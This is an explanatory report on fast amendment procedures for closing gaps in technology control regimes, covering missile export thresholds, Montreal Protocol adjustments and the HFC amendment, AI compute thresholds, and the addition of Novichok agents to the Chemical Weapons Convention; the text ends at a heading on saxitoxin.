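# Fast amendment procedures for closing gaps in technology control regimes

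## What is a fast amendment procedure, and what kinds of gap is it meant to close?

A fast amendment procedure is a set of rules, written into a treaty or law, that lets a designated body update lists and numbers without renegotiating the treaty or passing the law again. Most technology control regimes rely on control lists and thresholds. A control list is the annex or schedule that names the substances, goods, companies or practices a regime restricts. A threshold is a number, such as a missile's range or the computing power used to train an AI model, above which a rule applies. Regimes need fast amendment procedures because lists and thresholds go out of date, and anyone who reads them can see exactly where the restriction stops.

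Russia's Iskander missile is a simple case. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of states that restrict missile exports, is strictest about complete rocket systems that exceed a range of 300 km and a payload of 500 kg. A less strict category covers other complete systems with a range of 300 km or more. The Russian army's Iskander flies up to 500 km with a payload of 480 to 700 kg, according to *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)*, an entry in the missile database of CSIS, a Washington think tank. The export version flies 280 km with 480 kg, so as a complete system it falls outside both categories. *ISKANDER-E Tactical Ballistic Missile System*, a sales page from the Russian state exporter Rosoboronexport, gives the same two figures, and the trade site Army Technology says the export version was designed to meet the regime's guidelines.

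A gap is conduct that defeats a rule's purpose while staying outside its wording. It is debatable whether the export version of the Iskander missile is an example. The buyer does get a weaker missile than the Russian army has, which is part of what the threshold was meant to achieve. But the export version is only 20 km and 20 kg below the threshold, and it is hard to believe that so small a reduction removes the danger.

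### Why regimes use lists, and what a purpose-based ban does instead

Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, writes that export control assumes a state can define the items it wants to control, knows whom to keep them from, and can actually control them. Lists define these items. They give exporters certainty, since a firm can look up its product before it signs a contract. They make verification possible, because one inspector can measure a range or a concentration and another can repeat the measurement. They also suit customs work, because an officer at a port has a crate and a description of its contents, but usually no evidence of what the buyer intends. Evans notes that Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, had already seen that a law on seizing cargo could succeed only if people could tell which goods might aid an army.

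The 1909 Declaration of London, on the laws of naval war, is an early example of fast revision destroying the certainty that control lists were meant to provide. The declaration sorted goods into three lists: absolute contraband, conditional contraband and goods free to trade. Any state could move items to a more restrictive list on its own, which is about as fast as a revision procedure can be. Over the course of the First World War, Evans writes, essentially all trade became contraband.

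A clear limit also makes evasion easier, because a firm that knows the limit can design to it. The more the limit is a proxy for something else, the easier this becomes. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls thresholds on training compute (the total number of operations used to train a model) "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Regulators use compute because it tracks capability and developers can count it, but developers can also raise a model's capability by methods that add little or nothing to the count.

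A purpose-based prohibition defines the ban by the aim or effect of conduct, so it covers items that no list names. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines this approach with lists. It bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for a prohibited purpose, while its schedules of named chemicals mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely visit. A new nerve agent can therefore be missing from the schedules, and so not be subject to routine inspection, but still be illegal as a weapon.

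A purpose-based ban needs no new entry when a new product appears, but somebody has to prove the purpose case by case, often after the harm, so the delay can come back as argument over what the product was for. Legislators writing AI rules have moved between tests of what a model can do and fixed numbers. An early draft of California's Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models with enough training compute to match the expected performance of a 2024 model above 10^26 operations. The final text, as Pistillo and Villalobos record, replaced that test with fixed thresholds of 10^26 operations and a cost of 100 million dollars. The EU AI Act uses both a capability test and a number. Its extra duties attach to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. The European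 Commission can still find that a model below that number has these capabilities.

### Four kinds of gap

Gaps differ in what the regulated party changes. It may change the product so that it falls just below a threshold, as with the export version of the Iskander missile or the AI chips that Nvidia redesigned for China to stay under American limits. It may switch to an unlisted substitute, as when manufacturers replaced ozone-depleting refrigerants with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that the Montreal Protocol did not list until it was amended in 2016. It may route the same product through another company or country, as when a company on a list of barred buyers orders through an unlisted subsidiary. Or it may put a permitted technology to an unlisted use. The AI Act bans most software that infers the emotions of workers and pupils, but that ban does not cover a shop that uses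 the same software on its customers.

Each kind of gap needs a different repair. Lowering a numerical threshold catches a redesigned product. A substitute needs a new entry on the control list, which some regimes treat as a much more serious step than changing a threshold. To close a new route, the regulator has to add names or write a rule about ownership or destination. To cover an unlisted use, it has to add new wording to the prohibition itself. A regime may have a fast procedure for one of these repairs and none for the others.

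It is not always clear what counts as a gap. HFCs harm the climate rather than the ozone layer, so treating them as a gap in the Montreal Protocol required a broader view of its purpose.

### The ordinary treaty route

Without a special procedure, states change a treaty much as they made it, under default rules set out in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. They negotiate a text and then adopt it, which at an international conference takes two-thirds of the states present and voting unless they agree on another rule. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state. Each government then ratifies the change, formally consenting to be bound, often after passing the national laws it will need. The change enters into force once it meets the condition set in the text, typically a certain number of ratifications.

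The need for ratification also leaves some states outside an amendment. In this field, "amendment" on its own means a change to a treaty that binds only the states that ratify or otherwise accept it. Article 40 of the Vienna Convention lets every party take part in negotiating an amendment, but the result does not bind a party that declines to join. The old text continues to govern between a state that accepted the change and one that did not. A regime that updates its control list this way can end up with two lists in force at once, and the states that profit most from a gap are free to stay with the older one. Their territory may then become the new geographic route around the controls.

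Ordinary treaty amendment is also slow. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, faced this problem early because ship technology was changing quickly. Amendments to its first conventions took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had accepted them. As membership grew, according to IMO's *Conventions*, an amendment normally needed more acceptances than the original convention had needed to take effect. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety of life at sea (SOLAS) between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force.

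Changes to the IMO's own founding convention fared a little better. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, one set dated November 1993 entered into force nine years later, in November 2002. Another set in the United Nations treaty records, dated November 1991, did not enter into force until December 2008. Both sets bound every member once in force, which was possible because a treaty may depart from the default rule. They are therefore evidence of delay, but not of patchy coverage.

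### Five faster procedures

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer, the parties can adjust the controls on substances already listed without ratification. The decision binds every party, including any that oppose it. According to the clause reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an adjustment takes effect six months after the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty, circulates it, unless the decision provides otherwise. The parties adopted one set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gives 5 August 1996 as the date when all the adjustments to three of the Protocol's annexes entered into force. The process took eight months, including two before the notice was circulated.

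Tacit acceptance preserves consent but reverses the default, so a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. IMO devised its version in response to the failures just described. For most of the technical annexes of the 1974 SOLAS convention, changes are automatically accepted two years after governments receive the text, unless objections come from more than a third of those governments or from governments with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. IMO's safety committee can shorten the two years to one. IMO reports that changes now enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

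Related procedures let a state opt out of a change without stopping it for others. States usually have between 90 days and a year to do so, according to EIA UK's *Flexibility Mechanisms in the Global Plastics Treaty* (2025). The drawback is that trade can continue between states that opt out, as it does between Norway and Japan, which both opted out of the listing of minke whales under the convention on trade in endangered species.

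Arrangements that are not treaties use consensus list revision, in which any member can block a change by objecting. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states coordinate export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses). An experts' group prepares changes to the control lists, and a plenary that normally meets once a year, in December, decides on them. The agreed list needs no ratification, but it has no legal force of its own. Each government puts it into national law at its own discretion and pace.

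Two of the procedures operate within a single legal system. An interim final rule is a US regulation that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments on it. US agencies must ordinarily publish a proposal, take comments, and then wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), from the auditing office of the US Congress, describes two exceptions. An agency may skip the proposal if it finds for good cause that the usual process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, or if the rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. The second exception matters for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export control rules.

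A delegated act is the European Union's counterpart. The legislature empowers the Commission to change or supplement non-essential parts of a law, typically to keep the law and its annexes in step with technical progress, according to EUR-Lex's *Delegated acts*. The Commission consults national experts and adopts the act, which enters into force only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, where the member governments sit, objects within a deadline that is usually two months. Either can also revoke the power. The treaty article behind the procedure, also on EUR-Lex, reserves the "essential elements" of a subject to the legislature, so how much the Commission can change depends largely on which parts of a law count as essential. The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold this way.

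### Measuring closing time

Published figures for these procedures are not directly comparable. The IMO's 18 to 24 months and the Montreal Protocol's eight months both exclude the time before governments took up the matter. Closing time is a longer interval with five stages. It runs from the first documented exploitation of a gap to the date a binding rule covering it applies.

1. Detection, from the first act that exploits the gap to the first public record of that act.
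2. Proposal, from that record to a formal proposal by someone entitled to make one.
3. Decision, from the proposal to the adoption of a new text.
4. Entry into force, from adoption to the day the text takes legal effect.
5. National implementation, from that day to the day national law binds the people or firms that were using the gap.

Some stages can take no time. An interim final rule has no earlier public proposal, so the proposal and decision fall on the same day. A domestic rule also needs no further implementation. None of the five procedures directly addresses detection.

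The start date is the date of a sale, shipment or use, not of a design or an offer. If no delivery date is public, the date of a maker's announcement can be used instead. Russia first exhibited the export Iskander in 1999, but CSIS names Armenia, in 2016, as the first buyer, so counting from the exhibition would add seventeen years. If the conduct is older than the rule it evades, the start date is when the rule took effect, because there was no gap before then.

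The end date is the first day on which a binding rule applies to whoever was exploiting the gap. For a state, that is the day the rule enters into force, and for a company it is usually the day national law takes effect. Where national dates vary too widely to give one figure, the date of entry into force is used instead, so the closing time is a minimum. If a gap is still open, only its age can be measured. This applies to the export version of the Iskander missile, if it is a gap, because the regime's limits are still 300 km and 500 kg.

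Any such comparison has two biases, because it omits gaps that nobody noticed, and these are unlikely to resemble the others. First, a regime with good inspectors will record more gaps than one with no inspectors, so it may look leakier. Second, recorded detection times will tend to be too short, because the evasions that stayed hidden longest are the most likely to be missing.

The other bias arises because closing time ends when a rule enters into force, even if evasion continues. Stopping evasion then depends on inspectors, prosecutors and customs officers, whose work leaves no date to measure. In shipping, for example, IMO writes the conventions but has no power to enforce them. When a ship breaks the rules in international waters, the state whose flag it flies is responsible for imposing the penalty.

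## Why could the Montreal Protocol tighten CFC limits quickly but not reach HFCs?

The Montreal Protocol's control list included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from the start, but not hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). The parties could therefore tighten the CFC limits by adjustment, while controls on HFCs required an amendment that countries had to ratify. This difference in procedure accounts for only a small part of the delay in controlling HFCs, because most of the delay came before the parties had agreed on a text to ratify.

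CFCs are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. The 1987 text required developed countries to cut their CFC consumption to half its 1986 level by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties adopted an adjustment that replaced this target with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they adopted another that brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

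### The steps of Article 2(9)

Article 2(9) of the Protocol originally let the parties adjust the limits on listed substances and the substances' ozone-depleting potentials. A limit sets how much of a substance a country may produce or consume, and from what date. Ozone-depleting potential measures a substance's effect on ozone relative to a standard CFC. Limits apply to quantities weighted by this potential, so changing it changes how much a country may use. In 1995 the parties lowered the figure for methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, from 0.7 to 0.6, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995). Any adjustment must be based on assessments by the Protocol's expert panels.

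The clause does not restrict who may propose an adjustment, and in practice the parties do it. The Secretariat must send the proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties meet once a year, so a proposal that misses the deadline waits another year. In 2026 the Secretariat put forward an option to save money by meeting only every second year, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). That would have doubled the wait. In November the parties agreed to smaller savings, such as a shorter preparatory meeting in 2027, the Ozone Secretariat reported.

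At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a vote of two-thirds of the parties present and voting. Those two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries that vote (the treaty calls them Article 5 parties) and a majority of the other voters. Under the 1987 text, the two-thirds instead had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which let the largest consumers block an adjustment. According to the text published by the Ozone Secretariat, the London Amendment of 1990 replaced this consumption test with the double majority.

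Developing countries now make up about three-quarters of the 198 parties, so they could reach two-thirds without any developed country. The double majority requirement prevents them from passing a measure with only their own votes. It gives developing countries little extra protection today, because any two-thirds of a full meeting would already include most of them.

The parties have never used the vote. In July 2026 they held a special meeting to settle the membership of the committee that examines non-compliance, because the Eastern European states could not agree on a nominee the previous November. The Protocol's executive secretary, Megumi Seki, hoped to avoid a vote, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol". The parties approved the members by acclamation. They had left the committee incomplete for eight months rather than vote, which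 suggests a strong habit of consensus. The possibility of a vote may still make reluctant governments more willing to settle, but we can't measure that from a record without any votes.

Once the parties have decided, the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, sends out the notice that starts the six-month wait. No party can opt out.

### Seven rounds of adjustments

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The table below gives the timing of the first four rounds. The 1990 dates come from *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), and the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* covers the 1992 round.

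| Meeting | Adopted | In force | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 251 |
| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 301 |
| Vienna | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 242 |
| Montreal | 17 September 1997 | 5 June 1998 | 261 |

An adjustment takes effect eight to ten months after it is adopted, depending on how long the depositary takes to send the notice. After the Montreal meeting, that took 79 days. Proposals also have to circulate for six months before a meeting, so the whole process takes about fourteen months at best. The parties can choose a later date, as they did in Vienna when they set 1 January 1997 for the change to methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential.

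The parties used the adjustment power to bring forward the phase-out of methyl bromide. They had added it to the control list by amendment in 1992. In 1995 they adjusted the controls so that developed countries would cut consumption by 25 per cent in 2001 and 50 per cent in 2005, and stop in 2010. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) replaced that schedule with cuts of 25 per cent in 1999, 50 per cent in 2001 and 70 per cent in 2003, and moved the phase-out forward five years to 2005. No government had to ratify the change. Even so, the first of the faster cuts applied only from January 1999, fifteen months after the meeting, because users needed time to find alternatives.

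### Where the power stops

Article 2(9) covers only controlled substances, meaning those in the Protocol's annexes. Article 2(10) governs adding substances to the annexes and removing them. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires such changes to follow Article 9 of its parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer.

The parties adopt amendments and adjustments in almost the same way. Both require six months' notice and an attempt at consensus. If consensus fails, the parties can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote, without the double majority that an adjustment requires. Unlike an adjustment, however, an amendment then has to wait for ratifications before it takes effect.

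At the 1997 meeting, governments adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments bound every party from June 1998. The amendment, which set up a licensing system for trade in ozone-depleting substances, needed twenty ratifications and could not take effect before 1 January 1999 even if it got them sooner. It entered into force in November 1999, seventeen months after the adjustments, and at first bound only the states that had ratified it.

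In the Protocol's early years, the parties added substances several times even though each addition required ratification. The London Amendment of 1990 added ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 added methyl bromide and two further families of chemicals, including the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs and temporarily replaced them. The Beijing Amendment of 1999 added bromochloromethane. All three amendments now have 197 ratifications. The next amendment listed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Amendments* is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers HFCs.

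### How HFCs replaced the listed gases

HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, so manufacturers began switching to them from CFCs in the early 1990s, and later from HCFCs as well. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), mainly because the Protocol was phasing out CFCs and HCFCs. At that rate consumption doubles in five to seven years.

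Companies that switched from CFCs to HFCs were doing what the Protocol asked of them, so it is hard to call the switch evasion. It even helped the climate. The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's print of the treaty text, *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), lists each gas's global warming potential, which compares its effect over a century with that of the same weight of carbon dioxide. The value is 10,900 for CFC-12, once the standard gas in refrigerators and car air conditioners, and 1,430 for HFC-134a, which replaced it.

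The switch from HCFCs was less favourable. HCFC-22, long the usual gas in building air conditioners, has a global warming potential of 1,810. A common replacement, an equal mixture of HFC-32 and HFC-125, has one of about 2,090. Manufacturers thus replaced a gas that the Protocol was phasing out with one that was slightly worse for the climate and that no limit covered. The Ozone Secretariat's briefing projects that, without new controls, annual HFC emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

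### Seven years of negotiation

*10 Years After Kigali*, by NRDC staff members Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026), recalls that the environmental group was among the first to propose bringing HFCs into the Protocol, in 2008. Governments followed in 2009, when the island states of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed one amendment and the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed another. The parties adopted a text in Kigali on 15 October 2016, at the end of an all-night session.

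Some governments objected that an ozone treaty should not cover gases that do not deplete ozone, especially as the UN climate treaties already covered HFCs. Supporters cited the parent convention, which obliges states to protect health and the environment from adverse effects, including changes in climate that affect the ozone layer. They also argued that the climate treaties limit a country's emissions, while the Protocol limits how much of a gas anyone makes or buys, which is easier to control when a few producers supply millions of leaking appliances. The final text includes a clause confirming that HFCs also remain subject to the climate treaties.

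Negotiators dealt with the separate dispute over cost mainly by giving countries different deadlines. Most developed countries had to cut HFC use by 10 per cent in 2019 and must cut it by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. A smaller group, which includes India, Pakistan and the Gulf states, has until 2028 to freeze its use and until 2047 to cut it by 85 per cent.

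Several countries in this later group also argued that the substitutes for HFCs were unproven in extreme heat. The amendment allows an exemption for countries with high ambient temperatures, under criteria the parties decide.

Developing countries also wanted to know who would pay. Since 1990 the Protocol's Multilateral Fund has covered the extra costs that its controls impose on them, mainly with developed countries' money. Countries still argue over how large the fund should be. The Protocol's technology panel estimated in 2026 that the fund would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029, for HCFCs and HFCs together. In November the parties agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

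### From adoption to force

The Kigali Amendment took effect on 1 January 2019, 808 days after its adoption, because the negotiators had written that date into the text as the earliest possible start. The amendment needed only twenty ratifications, and it had them more than a year before that date.

How long the Protocol took to close the HFC gap depends on when one thinks the gap opened. It took more than 25 years from the first commercial use of HFCs as substitutes, though that measure is harsh because for much of that period hardly any government thought HFCs were the Protocol's concern. From the first formal proposals in 2009, it took between nine and ten years, including about seven to reach a decision. Both figures are minimums, since the limits began to apply to most developing countries only in 2024 and will apply to the last group in 2028.

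By October 2026, ten years after the amendment was adopted, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, and the Ozone Secretariat put their share of the world's population at over 92 per cent. The other 23 have no obligation to limit HFCs and do not yet face a trade penalty. The amendment will ban trade in HFCs between states that have accepted it and states that have not, but the ban needs seventy ratifications and cannot start before 2033. Until the ban starts, a manufacturer in a country with limits may sell HFCs to a country without them, subject to its own country's production limit and export licences.

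### What the parties can now adjust

The Kigali Amendment added Annex F, which names eighteen HFCs, and extended the definition of a controlled substance to cover them. The parties can now tighten the HFC schedules by adjustment, the faster procedure they used for CFCs. The later dates for developing countries are explicitly "subject to any adjustments".

The amendment also made global warming potentials adjustable. HFC limits are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a higher value for a gas means a country can use less of it under the same limit. The treaty lists these values as fixed numbers, which the parties can update as the science changes. Many of the HCFCs in the treaty's table have no value, and they count as zero until the parties adopt one by adjustment.

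If manufacturers adopt a fluorinated gas that Annex F does not name, the parties will need another amendment to control it. An adjustment to the HFC schedules would presumably also not affect the 23 countries that have never accepted the limits it would change.

### Was the procedure to blame?

Most of the nine to ten years after 2009 went on negotiation, where amendments and adjustments follow nearly identical rules. Amendments also need ratification, so a delay caused by the amendment procedure would have come after adoption. Once adopted, the Kigali Amendment took about eighteen months longer to take effect than a typical adjustment, partly because of the date the negotiators chose, so the procedure accounts for at most that much of the delay.

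The rival explanation is that governments disagreed about what to do, and there is good evidence for it. Before the Kigali meeting, the Ozone Secretariat had to combine four competing amendment proposals into one text. Earlier amendments had gone through the same procedure much faster. The parties brought HCFCs under control in 1992, five years after they signed the Protocol, even though industry was then relying on HCFCs to replace CFCs.

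The parties have not used the fast adjustment procedure to close a gap in the limits on methyl bromide, which exclude its use for quarantine and for treating goods before shipment. They restated this exemption in the 1995 adjustment, so they could presumably narrow it by another one. The exemption remains two decades after developed countries phased out ordinary uses. In July 2026 the Protocol's methyl bromide experts told delegates that atmospheric concentrations had stopped falling because the exempt uses continue, even though effective alternatives exist.

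The procedural explanation still has some merit. A proposal to add a substance raises the question of whether it belongs in the treaty at all, and opponents of HFC controls could dispute that for years before anyone discussed a schedule. The parties had settled this question for CFCs in 1987 and argued only about the pace of cuts. The need for ratification may also have led negotiators to offer more generous terms, since reluctant states would later have to accept them at home. But a consensus rule has much the same effect, and the parties have followed one for adjustments too.

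The clearest drawback of the slower procedure is that it binds fewer parties. If the parties had been able to adopt the same HFC limits by adjustment in October 2016, all 198 could have been bound by the middle of 2017.

### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

Judging by the Ozone Secretariat's list and the published accounts of the latest two annual meetings, the parties have not adopted an adjustment since 2018. Their recent disputes have mostly been about whether to collect information, which comes before changing any limit.

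One gap is the exemption for feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. The Protocol does not count these as production, on the assumption that almost none escapes. In November 2025 some governments proposed gathering more data because recent findings suggested that emissions were much higher than experts had assumed. Others objected to the extra reporting and questioned its purpose, given the exemption. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), the group could not agree on how to refer to halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas also used to make the insecticide fipronil, and the parties postponed the decision. Ending the exemption would probably take an amendment, because it is in the treaty's definition of production rather than in a schedule.

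Changing the control list would not help with HFC-23, because the gas is already listed and the remaining problem is identifying who emits it. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, and the Kigali Amendment requires producers to destroy it as far as practicable. Yet the Protocol's panels found that emissions inferred from the atmosphere exceed reported and estimated emissions by 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes. At the treaty's warming potential of 14,800, that is equivalent to between 142 and 197 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2025 one delegation wanted the panels to look more closely at eastern China, where a discrepancy had appeared around 2015, but the parties removed the reference. In November 2026 the parties adopted a decision encouraging governments to share data voluntarily.

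Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming, is the closest parallel to HFCs. Unlike HFCs, it depletes ozone, so the main legal objection to HFC controls should not apply to it. In July 2026 Lesotho, calling it the last ozone-depleting substance outside the Protocol, asked for a scientific and technical assessment. Bahrain, supported by Saudi Arabia and several other states, replied that countries were already stretched by their existing commitments, that developing economies depend on agriculture, and that other treaties were a better place for the issue. Russia denied that the gas had any connection with atmospheric ozone. Switzerland, the EU, Britain and South Africa were open to future talks. Lesotho had by then withdrawn its proposal so that it could consult other African governments, and said it hoped to reintroduce the proposal later.

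## How long did it take to add Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention?

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to its control list 826 days after an attack showed that the agents were missing from it. "Novichok" is a loose name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. On 4 March 2018, attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020. The attack was already illegal under the Convention's purpose-based ban, but governments did not have to declare Novichok agents as they did other nerve agents, which left a gap in verification.

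### The general ban and the three schedules

The general purpose criterion in Article II of the Convention defines any toxic chemical, and the ingredients for making it, as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical weapons. The types and quantities must also fit the purpose, so a government could not easily justify tonnes of nerve agent as medical research. In the treaty text published by India's National Authority for the CWC, Article III requires states to declare any chemical weapons they own, including unlisted chemicals that meet this definition.

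The treaty's three schedules guide declarations and routine inspections. They "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that the schedules sort chemicals by their peaceful uses. Schedule 1 lists nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with little use outside warfare. Schedule 2 lists chemicals with smaller-scale peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 lists those that industry uses widely.

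The strictest duties apply to Schedule 1 chemicals. A state must declare the facilities that make them and open those facilities to OPCW inspectors. It must also submit its production plans at least 90 days before each year begins, according to an OPCW (2026) note on declarations. It may transfer the chemicals only to other parties, normally with 30 days' notice. It does not have to declare laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine. Schedules 2 and 3 impose lighter versions of these controls on factories that handle more than set quantities. The Convention also provides for checks on plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by India's National Authority for the CWC.

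Before June 2020, a government could make Novichok agents, for example to test gas masks, without reporting them as Schedule 1 chemicals. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that a broad entry in Schedule 2 already covered some of them, but the agent used in Salisbury was not on any schedule.

### The procedure in Article XV

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention offers two ways to change the treaty. An amendment goes to a special conference, where a single negative vote defeats it. If it passes, it binds every party, but only after all the states that voted for it have ratified it. The simplified procedure in paragraphs 4 and 5 needs no ratification. It applies to all changes to the schedules and to administrative or technical changes to most other annex provisions.

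1. Any party sends a proposal to the Director-General, the head of the OPCW, who has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
2. The Executive Council, on which 41 of the parties sit, has 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection.
3. All parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes final.
4. If one party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year, decides at its next session.
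5. An approved change takes effect for every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference sets another period.

This is tacit acceptance, but an objection from one government is enough to stop automatic approval, whereas the shipping treaties require far more opposition. The objector can delay the change but cannot veto it, because the Conference can still adopt it by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus, and no party can then opt out. A proposal that meets no objection can take effect in about a year, slightly faster than an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol.

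### Two proposals and two objections

The British government said publicly on 12 March 2018 that the agent was a Novichok and accused Russia, which denied involvement. At a Council meeting on 4 April, Guatemala asked whether the case might call for a change to the schedules. Two weeks later, Russia recommended that the Director-General draft one. Neither step started the procedure, which requires a formal proposal from a party. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW at the time, writes that the governments involved did not fully appreciate this.

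The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The proposal described two large families of Novichok agents, including the one reportedly used in Salisbury. Russia submitted its own package on 29 November, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Two of the package's five parts fell within the families in the joint proposal, and a third was a single additional Novichok agent. The fourth consisted of carbamates, an unrelated class of nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth was a group of chemicals that some publications had linked to the Novichok name.

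The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision without opposing it. On 25 February the Council voted to reject the Russian package, largely because OPCW staff had found that the fifth part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April Russia objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference in November.

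Russia offered to merge the two proposals, but the sponsors of the joint proposal refused. In September, Russia dropped the disputed fifth part of its proposal. The Conference then adopted both proposals by consensus, as the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms.

| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Salisbury attack | 4 March 2018 | |
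| British public statement | 12 March 2018 | 8 |
| Joint proposal | 16 October 2018 | 218 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| Council's recommendation | 14 January 2019 | 31 |
| Russia's objection | 9 April 2019 | 85 |
| Adoption by the Conference | 27 November 2019 | 232 |
| Notice to all parties | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 180 |

Of the stages of closing time, detection took 8 days, the proposal 218, the decision 407 and entry into force 193. The count ends at entry into force because the change bound states directly. However, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, in the Government of Canada's treaty series, lists the change as in force for Canada only from 5 February 2021.

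If no party had objected to the joint proposal, it could have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months earlier than it did. The seven-month delay before anyone submitted a proposal was nearly as long, and Article XV sets no deadline for that stage.

The eight months brought some benefit, since the final list includes the carbamates and the extra Novichok agent that the joint proposal had left out. But the Council might well have accepted those additions in February 2019 if Russia had not tied them to the disputed one.

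The wait before entry into force gave states time to dismantle facilities and so avoid declaring them, because states have to declare only facilities that still exist when a change takes effect. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish its chemical weapons research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichok programme began. Its stated reason was that it had finished destroying its declared stockpile. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that Russia would not have to declare the site if it finished the demolition by June 2020. The Conference could have set a shorter wait, but it kept the default of 180 days.

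### Decades of earlier reports

Soviet chemists began developing Novichoks in the 1970s, and Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, those governments kept the agents out of the negotiations on the Convention because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. The Convention opened for signature in 1993 without them. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, later published their structures in his book *State Secrets*, about eleven years before the agents were added to the Convention. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011 but had no information to confirm the published claims.

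The Convention had been in force for 23 years when the listing took effect. The formal procedure, from the joint proposal to entry into force, took 600 days, or about 7 per cent of that time. A faster procedure would have done little to shorten the remaining years, because no government had wanted to propose an amendment.

Secrecy was a real reason for waiting that did not arise with refrigerants. A schedule entry has to describe the chemical well enough for a government to recognise it, so every new entry also reveals something about a weapon. Governments were still raising this concern during the 2018 and 2019 talks. The Salisbury attack probably weakened it, because the agents' existence was no longer much of a secret and the danger of leaving them unlisted was clear.

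### The earlier change for saxitoxin

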